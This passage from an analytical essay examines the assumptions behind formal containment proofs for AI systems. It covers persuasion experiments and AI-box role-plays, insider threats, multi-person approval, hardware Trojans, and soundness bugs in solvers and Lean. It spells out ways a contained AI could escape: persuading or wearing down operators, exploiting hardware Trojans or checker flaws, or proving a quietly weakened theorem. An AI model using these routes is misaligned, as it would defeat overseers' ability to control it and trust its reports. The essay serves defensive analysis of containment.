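Eve cannot copy an unknown photon, and she does not know which basis Alice used. If she measures each photon and sends Bob a replacement, she will choose the wrong basis half the time. In those cases, Bob's bit will be wrong half the time, even though his basis matches Alice's. The error rate is therefore

½ × ½ = ¼.

Alice and Bob compare a sample of their bits, notice the errors and abandon the key. The full security proofs cover every attack that quantum mechanics permits and set no limit on Eve's intelligence or computing power. In the version that Peter Shor and John Preskill published in 2000, if a fraction *Q* of the bits are wrong, Alice and Bob can extract a secret key whose length, per bit kept, is

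*r* = 1 − 2*h*(*Q*), where *h*(*Q*) = −*Q* log₂ *Q* − (1 − *Q*) log₂ (1 − *Q*).

They give up one *h*(*Q*) to correct the errors and the other to remove whatever Eve may have learned. The rate *r* reaches zero when *Q* is about 11%, and above that this method gives them no key.

The proofs also assume that Bob's equipment detects single photons as the theory describes. Lydersen, Wiechers and colleagues (2010), in *Hacking commercial quantum cryptography systems by tailored bright illumination*, showed that this was false for two commercial systems. Both used avalanche photodiodes, which respond to a single photon only while the voltage across them is high enough. At lower voltages, a photodiode acts as a light meter, and the electronics register a "click" when the light exceeds a certain power. A steady bright light lowers the voltage and keeps the detector in this state.

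Eve can now measure Alice's photons and send Bob a bright pulse that encodes her result. If Bob picks Eve's basis, the whole pulse reaches one detector, which clicks and gives him Eve's bit. If he picks the other basis, half the pulse reaches each detector and neither clicks, so the measurements that should have exposed her produce no result. Bob sees only that some photons are missing, which he expects because the fibre and detectors normally lose more than half of them.

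For this to work perfectly, a pulse strong enough to trigger any detector must be too weak to trigger one when split in half:

highest power that a detector needs to click every time < 2 × lowest power at which a detector may begin to click.

In the system made by ID Quantique, the two powers were 932 and 647 microwatts. Since 932 is less than twice 647, the condition held. Lydersen and colleagues demonstrated control of the detectors in both systems but did not build a complete eavesdropping device for either. Such a device had already worked on an experimental system with a 290-metre link. Eve would have an exact copy of the key, and Alice and Bob would see no increase in errors. The theorem that links *Q* to secrecy was correct, but it applied to a detector that behaved differently from the real ones.

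Small repairs could not easily rule out the attack. One obvious fix was to remove the resistor that caused the voltage to drop, but at least on the ID Quantique system, stronger light then heated the photodiode until it went blind anyway. Another was to put a power meter at the entrance to Bob's equipment. Lydersen and colleagues thought this looked adequate, but pointed out that the security proof would have to include the meter and that some control pulses might be too weak for it to detect. After the researchers reported the problem, ID Quantique introduced countermeasures.

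A more thorough response is to prove security without describing the inside of the equipment. Theorists had already started work on *device-independent* QKD, and fuller proofs followed in the next decade. Alice and Bob treat their devices as closed boxes. Each box has two settings and gives an output of +1 or −1. Call Alice's outputs for her two settings *a*₀ and *a*₁, and Bob's *b*₀ and *b*₁. If all four values were fixed in advance, then

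*a*₀(*b*₀ + *b*₁) + *a*₁(*b*₀ − *b*₁)

would always be 2 or −2, because *b*₀ and *b*₁ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is 2 or −2. The average over many rounds, *S*, could not be more than 2. Quantum mechanics allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83. If Alice and Bob measure an *S* above 2, something other than a prearranged list must be producing their outputs, and the proofs set a limit on how much Eve can know about them. At 2√2, she knows nothing.

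If Alice and Bob count every missed detection as an output, an eavesdropper who controls the detectors with bright light cannot push *S* above 2, because she is in effect fixing their outputs. If they discard the misses, as ordinary QKD does, she can choose which rounds are kept and make *S* look higher than it is. Device-independent QKD therefore needs equipment that misses very few detections, which is a large part of why the first experimental demonstrations did not appear until 2022.

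The proofs still make several assumptions:

- Quantum mechanics is correct.
- Alice and Bob choose their settings at random, and neither Eve nor the boxes can predict the choices.
- The ordinary computers that turn the outputs into a key work correctly and keep it secret.
- Eve cannot impersonate Alice or Bob in their public messages.
- No information leaves Alice's or Bob's laboratory except what the protocol sends.

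A box with a hidden radio transmitter could produce a perfect *S* and still broadcast the key. Even without a radio, a malicious box could store one key and leak it through the public messages of a later session if Alice and Bob reused the box. Device independence works because Alice and Bob can measure *S* from outside and infer that their outputs were not fixed in advance. No similar measurement shows that nothing else is leaving the room, so they have to assume it. The corresponding assumption for the example chip is *A*₃, that the wire is the only way out, and a containment proof needs it.

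## People with authority over the machine

Even if assumption *A*₃ holds and the wire is the only way out of the example chip, somebody still reads what comes down the wire. An AI system that can only choose from an approved list of 32-byte messages can give that reader little information, so a more useful device would let it write freely. Engineers could replace the list with a rule that the output must be plain text on a single screen, and prove that nothing else leaves the device.

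Let *o* be the text and *h*(*o*) whatever the reader does after seeing it. The route from the AI system to the outside world is then

AI system → *o* → *h*(*o*).

The proof restricts the system's output *o* to plain text but doesn't limit *h*(*o*), what the reader does in response, which could include carrying a storage drive out of the building. If the text persuades the reader to do that, the AI system escapes even though the theorem is true.

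### Where people come in

People affect a containment proof in at least four ways:

- They write the rules, and no proof checker can tell whether a rule is a good one.
- They hold the keys that authorise new rules and software, so they can replace the system that the engineers verified.
- They read the outputs and act on them.
- They service the hardware, and can add parts as well as replace them.

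Advocates of provable safety would keep people in these roles. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to keep writing the specification, with advanced AI helping to make sure that it includes every desirable property. That help is an output that can influence people. If the AI convinces the engineers that a necessary clause is redundant and they delete it, they will prove a weaker theorem than they intended.

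Tegmark and Omohundro also propose "provable meta-contracts", which are formal constraints on how anyone may change the rules. Such a contract might specify a voting procedure. Engineers could prove that the machine counts the votes correctly and rejects any change that lacks a majority, but they could not prove that the voters understood the change.

### Experiments on persuasion

There is good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds through text alone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The discussions lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants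 whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with the neutral chat, ordinary online workers moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved it by about 13 points. Debaters who returned after eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them reached 9.7, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

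The AI systems' advantage seems to come mainly from the amount of information they supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When limited to human length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

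The total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

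These participants had volunteered for a paid survey, nobody had trained them to resist persuasion, and they had at most £1 to lose. An operator guarding a containment device would know that an AI wrote the text, would have orders to refuse certain requests, and might lose her job if she agreed to one. A 13-point shift on a policy question does not imply any particular chance that she would hand over a key. Knowing that an AI wrote the text may not protect her much, however, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

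In other respects, the operator's position is worse. The AI system may have months to persuade her, and it may need to succeed only once. Instead of asking for its freedom, it could present a change to the rules as a routine correction, so that she approves it believing she is doing her job. This is closer to what the experiments tested, because it depends on whether she notices false claims among many plausible ones. She would know more about her subject than most participants knew about theirs, but that may help only a little. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less.

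The experiments are therefore a good reason not to assume that readers are immune to persuasion, but they don't measure how often trained operators fail.

### The AI-box role-plays

Concern about persuasion is much older than these experiments. In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, ran two role-plays for people who doubted that any AI could talk them into releasing it. In each, he played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, and they talked in a private text channel for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, although keeping it in would have won them $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

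Yudkowsky later played three more games against people who had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he writes that he won the first, lost the other two and then stopped.

Three wins in five games is very little evidence. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 15% to 95%. The players agreed to keep the conversations secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the arguments would have worked on a real operator, or whether the gatekeepers gave in partly because it was a game. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

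The rules he wrote after the second game also differ from real conditions. The gatekeeper has sole authority and may not consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players pretend that a week has passed and carry on. These rules exclude the precautions a careful organisation would take. Another rule handicaps the AI by counting only a voluntary release as a win. Persuading the gatekeeper to accept the blueprint for a dangerous machine would not win the game, although it could defeat a real containment system.

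Later players have added little. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reports playing once as gatekeeper and once as the AI, and winning both times. He also found Yudkowsky's rules inadequate and wrote his own. At most, the games show that someone can sincerely but wrongly believe that no argument would persuade him.

### Staff whom everybody trusts

Certifiers of network devices can assume that administrators are trustworthy, but the administrators' employers have to decide whether they are. To warn managers of nuclear sites, Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, collected cases in which organisations such as intelligence agencies, armies and banks got this wrong. They found that organisations with carefully selected staff often assume disloyalty happens only elsewhere.

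This confidence rests partly on background checks, which can miss insider threats. Aldrich Ames, who spied for Moscow inside the CIA, passed lie-detector tests. Leonid Smirnov was a trusted employee at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. A check at hiring would be even less useful against an AI system's influence, which would begin only after the person started work.

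Colleagues often notice warning signs without acting on them. In one study of computer sabotage by insiders, 97% of the saboteurs had already worried their supervisors or co-workers. The attacks were harder to predict than that figure suggests, because it leaves out everyone who behaved the same way and did no harm.

Staff can also stop responding to alarms. In 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences at Y-12, an American site that stores weapons-grade uranium. They set off several detectors, but nobody checked until they had been hammering on the wall of the storage building for some time. A new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the guards had apparently tired of checking them. An AI system could exploit the same weakness without persuading anybody, by sending many harmless but suspicious-looking outputs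 until its reviewers stopped reading them carefully.

Bunn and Sagan also criticise official definitions that treat every insider threat as malicious, since people cause serious incidents through carelessness or poor judgement. An operator whom an AI system had deceived would have no malicious intent either, so she would pass a loyalty test.

Bunn and Sagan chose their cases because something had gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often trusted staff fail. *Seven science-based commandments for understanding and countering insider threats* draws on 35 years of research and finds that understanding of some insider threats has improved but significant gaps remain.

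### Approval by several people

The usual remedy is to require several people to approve anything dangerous. The *Guillotine* design by Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), for example, requires five of its seven administrators to agree before anyone loosens an AI system's isolation.

To see how much this helps, suppose that any three of five administrators can change the rules, and that the AI system has a 0.1 chance of compromising each one independently. The chance that it compromises at least three is

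10(0.1)³(0.9)² + 5(0.1)⁴(0.9) + (0.1)⁵ = 0.00856,

or about 0.9%. The three terms cover exactly three, exactly four and all five administrators. With a single administrator, the risk would be 10%.

Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the AI system finds one argument that sways everybody. The risk becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00856 ≈ 0.058,

or about 5.8%. Requiring more approvals hardly reduces it further:

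| Approvals needed | Risk if each administrator is independent | Risk with a 5% chance of an argument that sways everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% |

These probabilities are only illustrative, but the five administrators likely share some risk. They all read text written by the same AI system, and they probably also have the same training, employer and deadlines.

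People can also defeat a safeguard that requires several people to cooperate without persuading them. Bunn and Sagan describe the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where the vault opened only if two managers worked together. Thieves took the families of two managers hostage, forced the managers to help, and escaped with £26 million. Insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Yet in a survey of nuclear security experts from most countries with weapons-usable material, none rated a conspiracy of several insiders as highly credible.

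Adding people can make security worse. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan gave three reasons this might happen with guards at nuclear sites: a single error can affect all of them, each may leave the work to the others, and the extra protection may encourage people to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of the three, including the shared error. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that these arguments call for careful thought about the number of guards but do not rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

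The same calculation shows when extra administrators stop helping. Suppose each of the five reads less carefully because four others are also checking, and the chance of compromising each one rises from 0.1 to 0.25. Even without a shared argument, the chance of compromising at least three is then 10.4%, slightly worse than the 10% for a single careful administrator.

An organisation can reduce the shared risk by ensuring that its administrators do not all rely on the same text. If three administrators must approve a request and only two read the AI system's output, the system cannot directly persuade enough people. The others could decide from test results or an independent review. The two readers might still persuade them, but the others would hear the argument second-hand and have other evidence to consider.

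### Narrower outputs, delay and rotation

Organisations can also limit the AI system's influence on each person, though this usually makes the system less useful. The simplest way is to restrict what the system may say. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, making an AI write at human length and speed cut its effect on opinion by only about 30%, so operators would need much tighter restrictions. A system that can answer only yes or no cannot argue, although its answer may still mislead a reader who trusts it. It also cannot explain its answer, write software or design a drug.

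Some tasks allow a long output that nobody has to read. If the AI system produces a mathematical proof, a checker can inspect it and show the operator only whether it is valid. This suits formally stated questions, but not requests for advice on policy or medicine.

The effect of persuasion also fades, at least over several months. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They found no remaining effect on donations after about four and a half months. An organisation could therefore make administrators wait before they approve a change to the rules. But the follow-up did not test a wait of a few days, and waiting may achieve little if the administrators keep talking to the AI system in the meantime. A delay of months would also make the system useless in an emergency, and a waiting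 period would not stop an operator who can plug in a cable without approval.

Rotating staff keeps the AI system from studying one person for years or building a relationship with her. It does not protect against persuasion at first contact, which took a median of 14 minutes in the experiments on opinion. It also exposes more people to the system. If one operator in a hundred would give in, and each decision needs only one operator, using 20 operators in turn instead of one raises the chance of employing at least one such person from 1% to about 18%. Rotation is safer when a change needs several approvals. It also leaves operators with less experience, and newcomers are less likely to notice that the system's answers have changed.

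Warnings about staff can also be lost when they move between posts. Bunn and Sagan describe Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. He had openly defended suicide bombing for years. The army kept detailed personal files only at each post and destroyed them when an officer moved on. The evaluations that moved with him were all positive, partly because his superiors knew he would soon be somebody else's responsibility. An organisation that rotates its operators would need records that move with them.

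A containment design can bar the people who talk to the AI system and read its outputs from changing its rules or entering the server room. A reader persuaded to release the system would then have to recruit a colleague. But the readers would often understand the outputs best, and they would have to convince someone less familiar with the system before anyone could act on a good answer.

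## The manufactured chip and the tools that verified it

An organisation can choose who runs a containment device, but it usually has little say over who makes the chip. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) cites a forecast that a production line for the smallest transistors would cost $20 billion by 2020. Most chip companies therefore send their designs to somebody else's factory, often overseas. If the factory alters the design, the containment proof no longer describes the actual chip. The engineers also depend on other people's solvers and proof checkers, which have faults of their own.

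### From design code to silicon

A chip goes through five stages before anyone can connect it to the cable:

1. Engineers write the design code, in a language such as Verilog.
2. A synthesis program turns the code into a netlist, which lists the gates and the connections between them.
3. A placement and routing program decides where each gate and wire goes. Its output is the layout, a file of polygons for every layer of the chip.
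4. A factory builds those layers on a silicon wafer.
5. Technicians cut up the wafer, seal each chip in a package and test it.

The processor proofs described earlier concern the design code, but engineers can extend them to the netlist and then the layout. An equivalence checker, usually built around a SAT solver, can prove that the netlist computes the same function as the code. A layout check then reconstructs the circuit from the layout's polygons and compares it with the netlist. The proof cannot extend past the layout file, because the next stage is physical silicon.

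After that, engineers rely on tests, which mostly check for manufacturing defects such as broken wires. These tests are poorly suited to finding a *hardware Trojan*, a malicious change to a chip. Suppose the factory altered the example chip so that one particular 32-byte message opened the gate. A tester who tried a billion random messages a second for ten years would have less than one chance in 10⁵⁹ of finding that message.

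### A Trojan with no extra parts

Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014, extended from a 2013 conference paper) showed that a factory could sabotage a chip by changing only the dopant in a few transistors. The change can hold a gate's output at a constant 0 or 1. It adds no gates or wires, and the researchers said the circuit "appears legitimate on all wiring layers" (quoted in Threatpost, *Researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans*).

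Their main example was the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In simplified form, it produces

*r* = AES(*K*, *c*),

where AES is a standard cipher, and *K* and *c* are 128-bit numbers that the chip renews from physical noise. The Trojan fixes all of *K* and all but 32 bits of *c*. The output still passes statistical tests for randomness, because the cipher scrambles whatever goes in. But someone who knows the fixed bits has only 2³² possible values of *c* to try, or about 4.3 billion. A processor that performs 100 million encryptions a second would need 43 seconds.

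The generator also tests itself by running known numbers through the circuit and comparing a 32-bit checksum with the correct one. A random choice of fixed bits has a one in 2³² chance of passing, so the saboteur can search in advance for one that passes. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), the Trojan changes 4 of the 32 transistors in a few storage elements.

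In a second example, Becker and colleagues altered an encryption component designed to resist power measurements so that it computed correct results but leaked its key through its power consumption. They worked from designs and did not manufacture either chip. They noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice.

A guard that released any message with a valid authentication code would be vulnerable to the first example if its key came from such a generator. The proof would depend on the key being secret, but an AI system that learned the fixed bits could work out the key.

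Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that inspectors can see dopant changes with a scanning electron microscope or a focused ion beam, contrary to what Becker and colleagues had assumed. Differently doped regions charge differently under the beam, so some look brighter than others. Inspectors first have to strip away the chip's upper layers, and *Two Countermeasures* describes the method as extremely difficult in practice for large, modern designs.

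More conventional changes are easier to find. In 2023, a team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy compared microscope images of four chips with layout files in which colleagues had secretly made 40 small changes. The team found 37, and the three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres across. This suggests using an older process to make a guard chip, which needs far less speed than an AI accelerator.

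Stripping a chip destroys it, so nobody can use this method to inspect the chip they install. If the factory altered the masks, the stencils for printing each layer, every chip made with them would have the change, and one sample might be enough to reveal it. A few substituted chips are harder to catch. If 10 chips in a batch of 1,000 are bad and a laboratory destroys 50 at random, it has a 60% chance of missing all 10.

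### A capacitor that counts

A dopant Trojan can use only the circuits already on the chip, which makes it hard to include a trigger that stays inactive during testing. Yang and colleagues showed that an attacker could build such a trigger by adding a single component. They assumed that the design company and the layout were trustworthy and that the attacker worked at the factory and had only the layout file. Even in their tightly packed design, a fifth of the area held no working gates, which left room for added parts.

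The trigger is a capacitor attached to a wire that rarely changes value in ordinary use. Each time the wire switches, a small capacitor with capacitance *C*ᵤ shares its charge with the main one, *C*ₘ, and raises the main capacitor's voltage *V* by

Δ*V* = *C*ᵤ(*V*ₛ − *V*) / (*C*ᵤ + *C*ₘ),

where *V*ₛ is the supply voltage. If the main capacitor is nine times larger than the small one, each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After seven quick switches, *V* is about 52% of *V*ₛ, ignoring leakage. If the switches come slowly, the charge leaks away between them. When *V* passes a threshold, the circuit forces a chosen storage bit to a new value.

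Yang and colleagues put this circuit into an open-source processor, the OR1200, and had ten chips made. The attack targeted the bit that determines whether a program has administrator privileges. An ordinary program could charge the capacitor by running unusual instructions in a tight loop, then confirm success by reading a register whose full contents are visible only to privileged programs. The attack worked on all ten chips at all six temperatures tested, from −25°C to 100°C. A set of standard test programs never triggered it. The Trojan took up less than 0.08% of the chip's area, whereas a purely digital version needed 91 components.

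A proof about the OR1200's design code would be true of the code, but it would leave out *V*, a state variable in the real chip. In the worked example of the gate, *f* represented a disturbance that forces the output high. A capacitor like this one would make *f* depend on recent messages, so *f* would stay at 0 through every test and become 1 when the AI system sent the right burst of bits.

This Trojan adds parts and wires, so comparing images of the chip with its layout is more likely to expose it than to expose a dopant change. Researchers have also looked for detection methods that leave the chip intact. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) uses a laser to read the state of a chip's circuits while the supply voltage varies, which can reveal a Trojan without triggering it. In *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness*, Hou, He and colleagues (2018) put the detector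 on the chip itself, which helps only if the factory builds the detector as designed.

### A solver that took numbers for bits

Engineers treat the answer "unsatisfiable" from an SMT solver as proof that a failure is impossible. A solver with a *soundness bug* sometimes gives this answer when a solution exists.

The software company TBTL found such a bug in cvc5, one of the leading SMT solvers, and describes it in TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver*. The failing case came down to one equation, in arithmetic modulo a very large prime:

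2*w*₀ + *w*₁ = 4.

One solution is *w*₀ = 0 and *w*₁ = 4, but cvc5 reported that there was none. The left side has the form of a two-bit binary number, which cannot exceed 3 if *w*₀ and *w*₁ are bits. The solver applied this rule before checking that they were bits. In effect, it added *w*² = *w* for both variables, which the problem did not contain. This is the same equation the gate proof needed for *e*. TBTL fixed the solver by moving six lines of code, and the developers accepted the change in February 2026.

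The bug affected one specialised part of cvc5 that uses Gröbner bases, but other bugs keep turning up elsewhere. Developers look for them by feeding solvers large numbers of generated formulas. *Once4All* (2025) uses a language model to write the programs that generate the formulas, and tests cvc5 and its main rival, Z3.

### Certificates

Engineers can avoid trusting the solver if it writes down a *certificate*, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check.

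Each line of a SAT solver's certificate is a clause, a statement that at least one of several conditions holds. The checker supposes that the clause is false, works out which values this forces, and accepts the clause only if it reaches a contradiction. Later lines may rely on earlier ones, and at the last line the checker must reach a contradiction without supposing anything. The certificate for the gate needs only one line. The gate's equation includes the clause "*out* is 0 or *e* is 1", so setting *e* to 0 forces *out* to be 0, which contradicts the failure's other condition, *out* = 1.

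Researchers have used proof assistants to prove that some of these checkers are correct. The main drawback is the size of the proofs being checked. A 2016 SAT proof of a result about Pythagorean triples was about 200 terabytes.

An algebraic certificate lists multipliers. For the gate, it asserts that

(1 − *e*) · *out* = (1 − *e*)(*out* − *ed*) − *d*(*e*² − *e*).

The gate's equation makes *out* − *ed* zero, and *e*² − *e* is zero because *e* is a bit, so the left side is also zero. The certificate consists of the multipliers (1 − *e*) and −*d*. The checker multiplies out the right side and confirms that it equals the left, without computing a Gröbner basis.

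A certificate would have exposed the bug in cvc5. To show algebraically that 2*w*₀ + *w*₁ = 4 has no solution, the solver would need a polynomial *q* such that

1 = *q* · (2*w*₀ + *w*₁ − 4).

At *w*₀ = 0 and *w*₁ = 4, the right side is 0 whatever *q* is, so no such polynomial exists. The engineers would have received an error instead of a false theorem. However, a certificate does not protect against a mistake in the program that translates the circuit into equations, because the certificate would then be valid for a different circuit.

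### False theorems in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that many mathematicians use. Its kernel, the part that checks proofs, is larger than the 300-line checker that Tegmark and Omohundro describe. In the summer of 2026, people found several ways to make the kernel accept false theorems.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. According to the developers' explanation, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check certain arguments in a definition. An independent checker, nanoda, did check them, but an older version had an unrelated bug, and the proof was constructed to exploit both bugs. The current version of nanoda would have caught it. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report.

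More cases followed in August. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.1 describe a bug that a researcher at OpenAI reported after the company's internal models found it. An OpenAI agent then built two exploits, both of which nanoda rejects. But nanoda shared another of the kernel's bugs and accepted a bogus proof based on it. A second checker therefore adds less protection than it would if the two programs' errors were independent.

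Another fault was in how Lean manages memory, a layer below the kernel's logic. Lean uses a 32-bit counter to track how many references point to each object in memory. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could overflow the counter and cause Lean to release memory that was still in use. An attacker could use this to make Lean accept a proof of a false statement.

These exploits all needed specially constructed input, so they are little threat to an honest mathematician, but they matter when a proof's author may be hostile. Lean's developers now encourage people to write more checkers, and Lean's Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel rejects all 97, which is reassuring about known exploits but cannot show that no others exist. Nine other checkers accept at least one of the invalid proofs.

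Some developers are trying to verify the checker itself. In *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro (2026) proved parts of a Lean checker correct and found a soundness bug along the way. His checker still had the flaw behind the Collatz "disproof" because it copied the official kernel's treatment of the relevant definitions.

A proof can also rely on more than the kernel. Lean's native_decide command runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function that returned an empty string according to its logical definition and a non-empty one when compiled. The security firm used this contradiction to derive a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The kernel was not at fault. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, including the extra one, and engineers need to read that list before they accept a containment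 proof.

### Where testers find faults in verified software

Faults in the checker are rare compared with faults in the unverified code around a proof. In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues at the University of Utah tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random programs, and compared the results from different compilers. They found more than 325 bugs. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, had several in its unverified front end. Another bug arose because CompCert's formal description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. The researchers found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisation stages after about six processor-years of testing.

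In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, and found 16 bugs. Most were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, and some of the others were in the specifications and the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols. Some of the bugs could crash servers or make them return wrong results.

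AI tools can now do this kind of testing overnight. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing a file of less than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had it search for bugs. Claude ran 16 testing programs for about 19 hours and tried nearly 106 million inputs.

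Claude found no memory errors in the library's own code, but it found one in the Lean runtime, the unverified C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n*, in arithmetic that wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, then

24 + *n* = 2⁶⁴ + 23,

which wraps around to 23. The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and could write far more than that into memory. A ZIP file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger it. A different file of the same size, which claimed to hold several billion gigabytes of compressed data, made lean-zip's archive reader run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about the archive reader. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.29.1 record a fix for the runtime.

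Claude did not know which parts had proofs, so a less thorough search probably does not explain the clean result for the verified code. But the tests mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, so they are weaker evidence about whether lean-zip ever produces wrong output.

### When an AI system does the engineering

AI systems increasingly write proofs that are too long for anyone to read. According to Trail of Bits, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines of Lean. The checker examines every line regardless of who wrote it, but when the author is untrusted, it matters more that the checker and the statement of the theorem are correct.

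*Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (Jones, 2026) warns that language models sometimes replace a theorem with an easier one and prove that instead. Engineers can prevent this by writing the statement themselves and keeping it where the AI system cannot change it. Lean's developers recommend the comparator tool, which checks a possibly deceptive proof against a statement from a trusted source.

A proof is also a file that another program has to read, and a malicious file can exploit a flaw in that program. *ELFuzz* (2025) reports a flaw in cvc5 that an invalid setting in an input file could trigger, possibly allowing an attacker to run commands on the machine. This affects the suggestion that a contained AI system could safely produce proofs that nobody reads if a checker told the operator only whether each is valid. An AI system that took over the checker could make it report a false proof as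 valid, and could also gain control of a machine outside its container. The checker would need containment too, preferably on a separate computer that can output only "valid" or "invalid".

Similar problems arise if an AI system designs the chip. A proof about design code holds no matter who wrote the code, but it rules out only the failures that the specification covers. Fadiheh and colleagues created a timing leak that caused no functional error by changing only 17 lines of code.

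The layout offers an attacker more freedom. Google already uses an AI system, AlphaChip, to position large blocks on its accelerators. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker could move wires so that one disturbs another electrically. A layout check would miss this because it compares connections, and wires that run close together are not connected. Engineers use programs that estimate this kind of interference, but mainly to catch accidents. Unlike the Trojans described above, this one would need no accomplice at the factory, because the factory would build exactly what the layout specified. An organisation that wanted AI help could let the AI write design code and leave synthesis and layout to conventional tools, which would give the AI much less control over where the wires go.

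## Whether a more capable adversary seeks out the excluded channels

Human researchers have already shown how most of these assumptions can fail, often with cheap equipment. Critics of containment proofs expect a superhuman AI system to do better and escape through the gaps that the proof leaves. If a device's proof is sound, it follows logically that any escape must exploit a false assumption. The critics' further claim, that a more capable adversary finds more of the false assumptions and can exploit them, needs evidence.

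### What follows from the theorem alone

The theorem about the example chip states that if all the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are true, only approved messages leave. Reading it backwards gives

an unapproved message leaves ⇒ at least one of *A*₁, *A*₂, …, *A*ₙ is false.

This holds for any adversary, and even without one. For example, if a cosmic ray flips the gate bit and lets a message out, the assumption that the silicon computes *F* is false at that moment.

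The list has to include assumptions that engineers may not think to write down, such as the soundness of the proof checker. It also has to include the assumption that the specification rules out every harmful output, which is false if permitted text can persuade an operator to help the AI system escape.

Although an escape implies that at least one assumption is false, a false assumption does not necessarily help an adversary escape. A server that emits a faint radio signal violates *A*₃, the assumption that the wire is the only way out, but nothing reaches the network unless somebody receives the signal and passes it on. Engineers can therefore use the theorem to identify where an escape would have to happen, but not to estimate how likely one is.

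An AI system that has read a containment proof knows not to waste effort on the gate logic, and it can use the proof's list of assumptions to decide where to look for a way out. Engineers could keep the list secret, but that would hide only the gaps that the AI system could not work out for itself.

### Why capability might matter

Yudkowsky's main argument was originally about an AI system's goals, not hardware. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* imagines programmers who build an AI to make people happy and discover that it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for this, and the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it starts to research a new one. They forbid it to administer any drug, and it plans to pay humans to do so. If *X* is the best way to reach a goal and a penalty rules out *X*, the next-best way is often *X*′, the closest variant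 that the penalty misses. Similarly, when a government bans a profitable practice, companies often switch to one that barely complies.

The argument has three conditions:

- The AI chooses actions for their results, or runs some other search that would favour *X*′ for the same reason it favoured *X*.
- The domain is *rich*, which means roughly that it is too large and irregular for people to list every relevant variant of *X*.
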